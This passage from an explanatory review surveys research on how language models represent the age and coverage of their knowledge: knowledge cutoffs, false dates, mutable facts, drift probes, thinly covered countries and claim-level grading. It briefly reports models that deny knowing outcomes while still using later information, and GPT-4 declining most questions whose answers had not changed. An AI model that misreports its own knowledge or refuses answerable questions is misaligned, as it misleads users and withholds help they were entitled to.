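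Whether a model claims to know something also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict the outcomes without giving a date, it claimed to know 39% of them already. When they told it to answer as of the previous month, that fell to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

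A model that follows the instruction should deny knowing the inflation figure for June, because nobody knew it on 31 May. But if the model had followed the instruction, its predictions should also have become worse, and they didn't. *ExAnte* (2025) found a similar problem in GPT, Gemini and Claude models. When told to use only information from before a given date, they still drew on later events, whichever prompting strategy the researchers tried.

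Any label that a model writes about its own answer may be unreliable, because one sentence in the prompt can change the label from "known" to "predicted" without changing the answer.

### Tests of newer models

FinDendro covers one country's financial facts, and its claims are all multiple-choice. Qian and colleagues caution that models may behave differently when they describe their knowledge in their own words. GPT-5 has since had successors.

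In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) tested 15 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Jia measured where the models' knowledge ends and how they respond to a false date, but didn't ask them whether they knew something, so the results can't show whether newer models answer that question more accurately.

Jia tested where a model's knowledge ends by giving it only a month and asking how the market had moved, usually 20 times per month. The measured cutoff is the last month for which more than a tenth of the answers recalled an outcome. For GPT-5.5 this was June 2025, six months before its stated cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was three months before the reliable cutoff of January 2026. Among the seven models with both a published and a measurable cutoff, the measured cutoff was earlier than the published one for five, the same for one and a month later for one. The test depends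 on how readily a model offers an outcome, so a model that often declines to answer may seem to know less than it does.

To test the effect of false dates, Jia gave the models a month's economic data as first published and asked for eight hypotheses about where the market was heading. Some prompts labelled the data with a date five and a half years off. Jia then compared how often the models predicted a fall in crisis months, such as late 2008, and in the calm years 2013, 2014 and 2017. He made this comparison twice, sorting the months once by the false date and once by the true date.

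If a model relied on the data, the difference should be larger with the true dates. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 45 percentage points larger with the false ones. Data labelled with a crisis date tended to produce crisis predictions, regardless of the figures. All six models that Jia classed as 2026-generation showed this effect.

Gemini 3 rejected a true date and these models followed false ones, but the results are compatible. Jia's false dates fell in years that the training text describes at length, while Karpathy's true date came after Gemini's pretraining data ended. In practice, a model may accept a wrong date from its system prompt just as readily. If a developer typed in a date once and never updated it, the model would work out the age of its facts from that date and could present a two-year-old fact as current.

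## Can a model tell which of its facts have probably changed?

No model can learn from its training about changes that came later, but it can learn that certain kinds of facts tend to change. Mutable facts, such as the name of a football club's coach, change over time, unlike evergreen facts such as the coach's date of birth. A model that had learned roughly how fast each kind of fact changes could estimate which of its facts are probably out of date, even without data on the specific changes.

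### The odds that a fact still holds

Suppose that facts of one kind change at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that one of them still holds after t years is

chance = e^(−rt)

If football coaches change at a rate of 0.5 a year, or about once every two years, the chance that a team still has the same coach after 18 months is e^(−0.5 × 1.5) = e^(−0.75), or about 47%. If a country moves its capital once in 500 years, the rate is 0.002 a year and the chance that the capital is the same after 18 months is 99.7%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that two claims that were both correct at a model's cutoff can differ widely in how likely they are to still be true. If the model was only 90% likely to have the right coach at its cutoff, the chance that its answer is still right is about 0.9 × 0.47, or 42%.

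The time t runs from the effective cutoff for that subject to the present, so an error in either date affects the result. The constant rate is also a simplification, because it implies that a coach hired last week is as likely to leave next month as one who has been there for ten years. For a president elected to a four-year term just before the cutoff, a rate of 0.25 gives a 69% chance of still being in office 18 months later, which is clearly too low.

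*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tested six open models on sorting 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer should change, from "within an hour" to "never". Gemma 3 27B did best, with 52% correct, or 79% if a neighbouring class also counts. The reference labels are uncertain, because another model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced them, and human annotators agreed with 76% of them in a sample of 240 questions.

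Even a small error in estimating how often a fact changes can matter. A fact that changes about once a year has a 22% chance of still being true after 18 months, while one that changes about every three years has a 61% chance. How often a fact changes can also depend on the situation. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. When the researchers gave Gemma two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes, it got both right in only 15% of cases.

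### Do models distinguish mutable facts from evergreen ones?

An early study, *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), looked inside models for a distinction between facts that change and facts that don't. It tested six models with 7 billion parameters on 47,000 questions about 35 kinds of fact. A model could be less confident about a footballer's club simply because its training text may name several, so the study included unchanging facts with more than one right answer, such as the countries that border France.

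Confidence here means the probability of the first token in a model's answer. For Llama 2, it averaged 0.55 on evergreen facts with one answer, 0.41 on evergreen facts with several and 0.28 on mutable facts. The drop from 0.41 to 0.28 suggests that the number of answers wasn't the only factor. But in the chat version of Llama 2, the three averages were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. That version scored 32 on mutable facts and 56 on single-answer evergreen facts, on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer, yet its confidence was only 0.09 lower on the mutable facts. In the other two models with instruction training, confidence was about 0.2 lower on mutable facts than on single-answer evergreen facts.

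Fierro and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish mutable from evergreen facts by the models' activations. The probes were 74% to 89% accurate on kinds of fact that were not in the probes' training data. A classifier that had only the wording of the question templates reached 60% to 64%, so the activations contained information beyond the wording. The researchers also compared facts about equally well-known subjects and found that fame couldn't explain the result. The models therefore seem to represent mutability in a fairly general way, but knowing that a kind of fact can change isn't enough to tell whether a particular coach has left.

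How models use this distinction is less clear. When prompted to imagine that a fact had changed, four of the six models adopted the new answer most readily for mutable facts. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) has 11,378 questions and uses the number of edits on Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata to estimate how often a fact changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports the opposite result for *DYNAMICQA*, where new text changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change. If that is right, models are hardest to correct on the facts that most often need correcting. The two studies measured mutability differently, so neither refutes the other.

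In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models directly whether the answers to questions could change over time. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from real users of an AI assistant. Linguists labelled each question as mutable or evergreen. The models were given ten examples, then answered yes or no for each test question. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of questions a model placed in a class that belong there with the share of that class's questions it found. A perfect score is 1.

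| Model | Average F1 over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 (small classifier trained for the task) | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random answers | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

The best general models were quite good at this, and a specialised classifier that needs little compute was better. The classifier had trouble with superlatives, and classed the most popular social network in the world as an evergreen fact. It did the same with the number of works Stephen King has written, which can change while he is alive. Classifying such a question correctly depends on whether the person is still alive, and the model's information about that can also be out of date.

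The models' uncertainty was a much weaker sign of whether a fact could change than their direct answers were. On 400 questions, half of them mutable, Pletenev and colleagues compared the linguists' labels with two common measures of uncertainty, perplexity and the entropy of the model's token probabilities. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, and even the highest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The researchers also recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web for the same questions. Its choices correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with those labels and the classifier's predictions of mutability, but at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. GPT-4o's decision to search evidently had more to do with the kind of question than with how unsure a model was of the answer.

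A model may not be able to answer a question even if it is evergreen, meaning its answer doesn't change over time. Across six sets of questions, the classifier's evergreen score alone predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would be right about as well as chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). Few of those questions had answers that change, so most of the model's errors had causes other than outdated knowledge.

### A probe for facts that have changed

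*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) argues more ambitiously that a model's activations show whether a particular fact has changed since the model was trained, a change the paper calls temporal drift. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners, each for a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They took the correct answers from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. They tested six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

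A fact counts as changed if the person or company holding the position in the year of the question took it over after the model's cutoff. The table shows answers from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

| Llama 2's answer | Changed after the cutoff? | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct holder | No | 279 |
| An earlier holder | No | 130 |
| Any other wrong answer | No | 1,611 |
| A holder who had left before the cutoff | Yes | 190 |
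| The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Yes | 165 |
| Nobody on record | Yes | 864 |

The remaining 272 answers fell into other categories or were unusable. For 864 of the 1,219 changed facts in the table (71%), Llama 2 named someone who had never held the position. So in most of the "changed" cases, the model was not repeating something that used to be true.

For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the start of the answer, using 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. The probes distinguished changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. Entropy, other confidence signals and probes designed to detect correct answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. When the researchers removed the directions that indicate correctness and uncertainty from the activations and retrained the drift probes, the AUROC changed by no more than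 0.001. They conclude that drift is separate from correctness and uncertainty, and that no method based on confidence can detect it.

A probe could score well just by picking up the year in the question. For Llama 2, a question about 2012 can't concern a change after the cutoff, but a question about 2025 often does. Elbadry and colleagues noticed this problem and restricted the probes' training and testing to years after each model's cutoff. The average AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.89, and the best probe was at a different layer in five of the six models.

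That restriction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the later years still contain more changes. At a rate of 0.5, 39% of coaches will have changed one year after the cutoff and 86% after four. The AUROC was highest (0.95) for Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff and so the widest range of later years, and lowest (0.83 to 0.85) for the three models with a cutoff of June 2024. We would expect this pattern if the probes used the year, but those three models also had fewer changed facts to learn from, which could explain their lower scores.

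### What could the probe be detecting?

The changes happened after these models were trained, so a model has no record of whether a coach left a month after the cutoff or stayed for five years. The probe can only predict a change, either from the question or from information in the training text.

The kind of fact is an obvious clue. Take 100 questions about coaches and 100 about company owners, two years after the cutoff. If coaches change at a rate of 0.5 and owners at 0.05, about 63 of the coaches and 10 of the owners will have changed. Now suppose a probe gives every coach a high score and every owner a low one. Comparing each of the 73 changed facts with each of the 127 unchanged ones, and counting ties as half, its AUROC is

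(63 × 90 + ½ × (63 × 37 + 10 × 90)) / (73 × 127) ≈ 0.79

This probe uses no information about any individual coach or owner, yet it comes close to the lowest published result. The rates are invented, but all four kinds of fact appeared in both training and testing, so the real probes could have learned such a rule.

The training text may also contain clues about particular people, such as a chair's announced retirement or a prime minister's eleven years in office. Thin coverage could be another clue if small clubs are both less written about and quicker to replace their coaches. Activations do carry information about coverage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used probes to recover the order in which a model learned its facts, and found that extra training on a set of facts shifted the activations for those facts further towards the "recent" end. A drift probe might therefore partly measure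 how much, or how recently, the model had learned about a club.

One control tested whether the probes had only learned to recognise the names of former office-holders. In all six models, drift scores were high when the model wrongly named a former holder for a fact that had changed, and low when it did so for a fact that had not. The old name therefore can't be the only clue, but the probes could still be relying on the year, the kind of fact or the length of tenure.

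The researchers' main evidence comes from asking pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions. For example, a club's change of coach in early 2023 would fall after Llama 2's cutoff but before Mistral 7B's cutoff of September 2023. If the probes respond to what each model knows, Llama 2's probe should give the higher score. Across twelve pairs, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher was between 0.975 and 0.998. Because both models got the same questions, Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the questions can't explain the difference.

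But each model had its own probe, and the researchers trained each one on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. If the probes had learned only how often coaches change, they would still give different scores for a question about mid-2024. Llama 2's probe would put the chance of a change at 58%, because 21 months have passed since that model's cutoff, and Mistral's would put it at 31% after nine months. Llama 2's would score higher every time, even though neither probe used anything the models know about the club. The largest comparison also had 985 questions, but a fifth of the dataset is only about 700, so it must have included facts from outside the held-out fifth. The researchers may have used those facts to train the probes.

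A fairer test would be to train a classifier on only the text of the questions, with the same labels, and measure how much better a probe on the activations does. Elbadry and colleagues' baselines don't include such a classifier. Another test would be to train the probe without any questions about coaches, then test it on those questions. Fierro and colleagues used both kinds of control for mutability, so their more modest claim is easier to accept.

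Another result from Elbadry and colleagues is better supported. Among changed facts, a second probe distinguished answers that named a real former holder of a position from answers that named someone with no record of holding it, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This requires no knowledge of the future, because the training text could have linked the former holder, but not the invented one, to the position. A reader who knows that a name was once correct can look for a successor, but an invented name doesn't help with that search. Some samples were very small, though. Qwen 2.5 named a holder from before its cutoff for only 18 changed facts.

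### Would the probe work on other facts?

In their appendix, Elbadry and colleagues limit their claims to clear-cut changes in the four kinds of fact they tested. Some changes are more gradual than a company getting a new owner. A scientific consensus, for example, can shift over a decade, with no date on which the old view became wrong. They also leave open whether the result holds for the largest models. Their probe needs examples that someone has already labelled as changed or unchanged.

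If the probe mainly relies on the year and the kind of fact, it would have little information about a new kind, such as tax thresholds. A table of typical rates of change would then work just as well, and people could check it. If the probe has learned more general signs of change, such as a long tenure or an announced departure, some of its skill might carry over to other positions. The published tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

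The models seem to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed a direction associated with drift from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. In Mistral and Llama 3.1, fewer than 10% of answers changed. A warning would therefore have to come from a system that monitors the activations, which in practice only the developer or someone with an open model could run.

Such a system could search whenever the probe's score was high. Elbadry and colleagues write that this gives comparable accuracy at a lower retrieval cost, but they report no experiment testing it and no figures for its accuracy or cost. Their appendix mentions selective retrieval as future work.

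Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, ran an experiment of this kind with older and much weaker models. They trained a small model to predict how long a fact lasts, using the start dates of successive answers in Wikidata. On questions from real searches, its predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration.

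They then asked 322 questions, counting the 2021 answer as correct. T5, a model trained on answers from 2018, got 17.4% right from stored knowledge. A system that always searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia got 19.6%. A system that searched only when the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed got 20.5%, and it searched for 45.7% of the questions. Its lead over always searching is about three questions, which could easily be luck. The reduction in searches is more convincing, since the selective system did about as well with fewer than half as many.

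A model without a reasonable estimate of how long facts last may withhold many answers that are still good. On the same questions, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. As a signal of change, its refusals have an AUROC of only (1 + 0.95 − 0.79) / 2 = 0.58.

### Confidence in outdated answers

Ordinary confidence scores can miss outdated facts because a model may assign as much confidence to an outdated fact as to a current one. Its weights don't change after training, so the same question gets the same confidence three years later, even if the answer has changed. In Zhang and Choi's test, the same T5 model got 36.0% of the answers right when graded against 2018 facts and 17.4% when graded against 2021 facts. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26.

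Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident, for answers that named a holder from before the cutoff when the fact had since changed again. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for these outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. The model was more confident in about 31% of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer. That figure would have been 50% if confidence did not help distinguish outdated answers from correct ones. Entropy therefore gives some warning, but a reader who trusted every confident answer would still accept many outdated names.

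This also makes the claim that confidence can't detect drift look too strong. The near-chance scores were for distinguishing changed facts from unchanged ones, and the models were often wrong about both. Llama 2 gave the correct holder for only 279 of 2,020 unchanged facts. A confidence score is meant to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it can do that moderately well without showing whether a fact has changed.

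The survival calculation is a partial remedy because it accounts for the time that has passed. When Zhang and Choi multiplied T5's confidence by the estimated chance that each fact still held, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell back to 0.13. Lowering every confidence by the same amount reduced the gap only to 0.18, so treating facts differently helped. T5's adjusted confidence was about right on average, but the AUROC stayed at 0.77, so it was no better at showing which answers were wrong.

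## Which subjects does a model know only thinly, and can it tell?

A model can lack even a fact that has never changed if few of its training documents mentioned it. For most models, only the developer can check how often the training documents mention a fact, so researchers have studied open models, whose training text anyone can search, and compared how well models answer questions about different places.

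### How often does the text have to repeat a fact?

Each time a fact appears in training, the program adjusts the weights slightly towards it. A fact in 10,000 documents gets thousands of these adjustments, while a fact in three documents gets only a handful, which later text about other things can undo. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), adds that learning a general guess often reduces the prediction error more easily than learning the rare fact. For example, a model may learn that a person born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant without learning who a particular person born there was.

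Most subjects appear rarely in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte public training text of the OLMo models, for the names of people, places and other things listed in Wikidata. About two thirds of the names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues reported that models have trouble learning the many facts that each appear only rarely. The same year, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, a set of questions about roughly 11,000 subjects of varying popularity. The models in *LMEnt*, with up to 1 billion parameters, answered at most 7.4% of PopQA correctly, but they got 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. SmolLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter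 model trained on at least twenty times as much text, scored 14.9% overall and 73% on those questions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested whether OLMo-7B could recall 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma, the model's training data, that contained both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". The chance of recall rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the count (r = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect line), so going from 10 documents to 100 would add about as many percentage points as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

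That correlation describes groups of facts with similar counts, and it is harder to predict whether the model will recall a single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the cutoff count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English the best cutoff was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. In French and Spanish the best cutoffs were right only 64% and 60% of the time. The model recalled many facts with low counts in those languages, which the researchers attribute to transfer from English, mainly for facts that involve names.

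Counts are therefore better for grading a whole subject than for grading a single claim. A chart's survey grade has the same limit, since it covers an area and can't show whether the chart is missing a particular rock.

### Gaps between countries, regions and languages

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, recalled notable events from 2015 to April 2025. The events came from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and for the world as a whole. A language model wrote questions from the sources those pages cite, mostly news articles. The final set has 23,446 questions in 13 languages.

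The researchers looked separately at events before 2023, which all nine models' training periods covered, to make the comparison fair. Accuracy for nine of the countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. The countries' ranking by accuracy was similar to their ranking by gross domestic product (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order) but only weakly related to their ranking by population (0.15). The researchers think this is because richer countries are better represented in the training text, but they could not check this directly.

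Some of these figures rest on few questions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has only 31 English questions about events before 2023, so each answer changes its score by about 3 percentage points. The questions also differ by country, and Wikipedia's summary for one country may list more obscure events than another's.

Coverage also varies within countries. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, on topics from farming to dialect. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the questions from institutional documents, volunteers checked a quarter of the drafts, and another model screened the rest. Across 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, there was a twelve-point gap between the regions with the highest and lowest scores. The best of these models, the French-built Luciole-23B,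 got 81% on the Paris region, Île-de-France, and 65% on Centre-Val de Loire, just to its south.

The regions ranked in much the same order for French, European and general-purpose models, which the researchers take as evidence of uneven training text. But every model answered the same questions, so the order would also be the same if the questions about Centre-Val de Loire were harder.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, avoid much of this problem by asking the same 100 questions about three countries, for example what the total fertility rate is. They ask each question in five languages, because a model that gets a Nigerian figure wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but be unable to use it when the question is in Yorùbá. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

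| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the Nigeria scores by only 9 points, so missing knowledge explains more of the failures there than weak language skill does. The same switch lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the UK and the US, where the models had more knowledge and their scores could fall further.

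Afolabi and colleagues also left the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points, which suggests that the models had little difficulty expressing answers in those languages. But they still had to understand the questions, so this doesn't fully rule out a language problem.

How recent the data is may explain part of the gap. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single 2024 health survey, whose final report appeared in 2025. For some of the models, that is either after the cutoff or in the last months before it, which are thinly covered. The researchers reply that the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three of these.

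Coverage also varies by kind of fact. In an extension to all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 96% of the questions on culture right and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on official statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the format of the statistics explains the low score. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. If they are right, a subject can be thinly covered in training even though anyone can look it up.

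Researchers have measured thin coverage best in geography, but Badhe and colleagues list other thinly covered subjects, including rare diseases, local statutes and the history of communities whose records were digitised late. In one study they cite, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

### Do larger models close the gaps?

Much of the work on frequency used small models. In *LMEnt*, whose largest model has 1 billion parameters, extra size mainly helped with facts whose subject and answer often appeared together. If that pattern held in larger models, extra size would help most with what models already knew best.

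He and colleagues seem to offer evidence against this. They asked OLMo models to confirm marriages between a famous person and someone with fewer than 1,000 mentions in Dolma. When the question named the famous partner first, the 13-billion-parameter model confirmed 34% and the 32-billion-parameter model 71%. But all the marriages were real, and a single "yes" across up to 36 wordings counted as confirmation, so a model that says yes more readily would also score higher. On pairs of twinned towns in which one is rarely mentioned, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B confirmed 89% and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model 18%. Llama is unlikely to know five times as many of these pairs.

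Newer models have also gained more from recent data than from deeper coverage of the past. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, which has an earlier cutoff, across all the events in *TiEBe*, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023.

The French results are more encouraging. Among the 32 open models in *CARTE*, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 28 points. The best of them answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with about 85% for GLM-5.3 and 95% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, but that doesn't apply to GLM. On the hardest questions, none of the 32 got more than 41%, while GLM-5.3 got 62% to 69% and Gemini 89%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers classed a question as hard when most of the 32 models failed it.

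Stronger models do hardly any better on Nigerian statistics. The three strongest in *NaijaFacts*, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored 66% to 79% on the UK and the US but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria when asked in English. That gap of at least 37 points is wider than the 30-point average for all eight models. By contrast, the language of the question now makes little difference to the strongest models. When the questions about the UK and the US were asked in Nigerian languages, the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 changed by between −6 and +3 points, while those of Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 fell by 28 to 32.

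### Familiar names and missing facts

If a model's activations show how well it knows a subject, they could provide a warning without anyone counting documents. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into a few active patterns, called features, from a large set. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. The search had four steps:

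1. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs.
2. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the subjects in between.
3. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the end of known names and of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.
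4. They took each feature's lowest score over the four types of subject and chose the feature for which this was highest, so that it would work for all four. They did the same in reverse to find a feature for unknown names.

One of the chosen features responded to "Michael Jordan" and the other to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The pair also distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

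These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the 2B model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature led it to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The added signal was about twice as strong as the model's own activations, so these tests don't show how much the features normally affect its answers. But removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer, which suggests that the model does use it. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

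Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Claude model. The paper reports that the model responds to factual questions by default by saying it doesn't know, but features for known names switch off this default and allow it to answer.

This mechanism can misfire because it responds to the name in a question rather than the fact being asked for. Suppose someone asks for the title of a minor paper by Andrej Karpathy. His name appears often enough in the training text to activate the "known" features, which suppress "I don't know". If the model never stored the title, it will probably invent a plausible one.

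The same thing could happen with national statistics. "Nigeria" is a familiar name to any large model, and Opus 5 answered nearly all the questions on African politics correctly, so a signal based on the name would not warn that the fertility rate is missing. Ferrando and colleagues' features may work less well in such cases than their examples suggest, because the researchers discarded subjects if the model knew only some of the facts about them. Neither they nor Anthropic tested national statistics.

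A signal that responds to the whole question might do better. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to be more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors.

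A signal in the activations also helps readers only if it affects what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B model whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Every question in *CARTE* included "I don't know" as an option. Most of the competitive open models rarely chose it, even though they got most of the hard questions wrong. The prompt told them to pick the correct answer, which may have made them less likely to choose "I don't know".

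### Estimating coverage from outside

The number of statements Wikidata holds about a subject seems to be a weak guide to how often that subject appears in training text. Someone without access to the training text might still try to use it to estimate coverage, since Wikidata lists millions of subjects and its statements are easy to count. But when He and colleagues compared the logarithm of this count with the logarithm of the number of times each subject's names appear in the training corpus Dolma, the correlation was only 0.29. The Wikidata count therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.29² ≈ 0.08).

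One likely reason is that a database can hold many entries about a village that hardly anyone has written about. The counts from Dolma are also imperfect because they come from matching names, so the count for a footballer called John Smith includes mentions of every other John Smith. More careful counting might give a higher correlation, but the present one is too weak to grade a single subject.

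Counts of mentions in one open training text may be a better guide to other models. A study by He and colleagues found that models recognise a marriage more easily when the question names the more famous partner first. When the less famous partner had fewer than 1,000 mentions, OLMo's 32B model scored 71% with the more famous partner first and 45% with the order reversed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose training text is not public, showed the same pattern with counts from Dolma, an open training text (74% against 55%, and 32% against 22%), so the counts evidently carry over to some extent. One fact may also need two grades, one for each order of the question.

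For larger groups, crude indicators are somewhat useful. A country's gross domestic product roughly indicates how well models know its news. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language roughly predicts how well models answer in it, but Nigerian Pidgin is a clear exception. It has about 1,600 articles, the fewest of the four Nigerian languages in *NaijaFacts*, yet models handle it best, probably because it is close to English.

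A more direct method is to test the model on a sample of questions from each subject. If it gets 28 of 100 randomly chosen questions right, its accuracy on that subject is probably between about 19% and 37%. That range is precise enough for a coarse grade like those on a chart, and the method requires no access to the weights or the training text. The subjects would have to be narrow, though, because a single grade for "Africa" based on Opus 5's overall score of 40% would be far too low for politics and too high for birth rates.

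## How accurately can each claim in an answer be graded?

A grade for a whole subject can't show which sentence in an answer is wrong. To find that out, a system has to split the answer into claims, score each one and turn the scores into labels. Current methods do this well enough to suggest which claims a reader should check first. But when most of an answer is true, most of the claims they flag are true as well.

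### Splitting the answer

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer", which contains five claims, one for each profession. The answers in the paper's experiments had about 25 claims each, or five per sentence.

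A claim can lose its context when it is split from the rest of an answer. A fact-checker can't verify "He finished second" without knowing who he is and which race he ran. Adding every detail would make claims unwieldy, so *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In its example, a claim about a man's comments left out that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and the evidence led to a different verdict for the claim than for the original sentence. *TriQua* (2026) doesn't count a vague claim as a splitting error if the original text was just as vague.

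The size of the claims also matters. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Very small claims are hard to grade with methods that question the model about each one. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has five right answers, so a model that answers "comedian" one time and "writer" the next seems unsure even though both are correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead would reveal the answer.

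### Token probabilities

The score that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model calculated while writing. Suppose it wrote "born in 1931" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.30. Their average is 0.72, which is fairly high despite the doubtful year because the other two words were easy to predict. Their product is 0.26, which reflects the doubt better but also gets lower as claims get longer.

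Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared eight such formulas in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. The sum of the logarithms, which puts claims in the same order as the product, was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but other formulas were better calibrated.

Token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model that has firmly stored a birthplace may still split probability between "born in Vienna" and "a native of Vienna", which lowers the probability of each. Some companies don't release these probabilities. An open model can score the text instead, but as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the open model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

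### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that invents a fact will often invent a different one the next time. A system can therefore ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check how many of the new answers support each claim. Bouchard and colleagues' simplest version is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m

where m is the number of new answers and each s is the probability, according to a small separate model, that one of them implies the claim. If five new biographies give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the claim scores 0.56.

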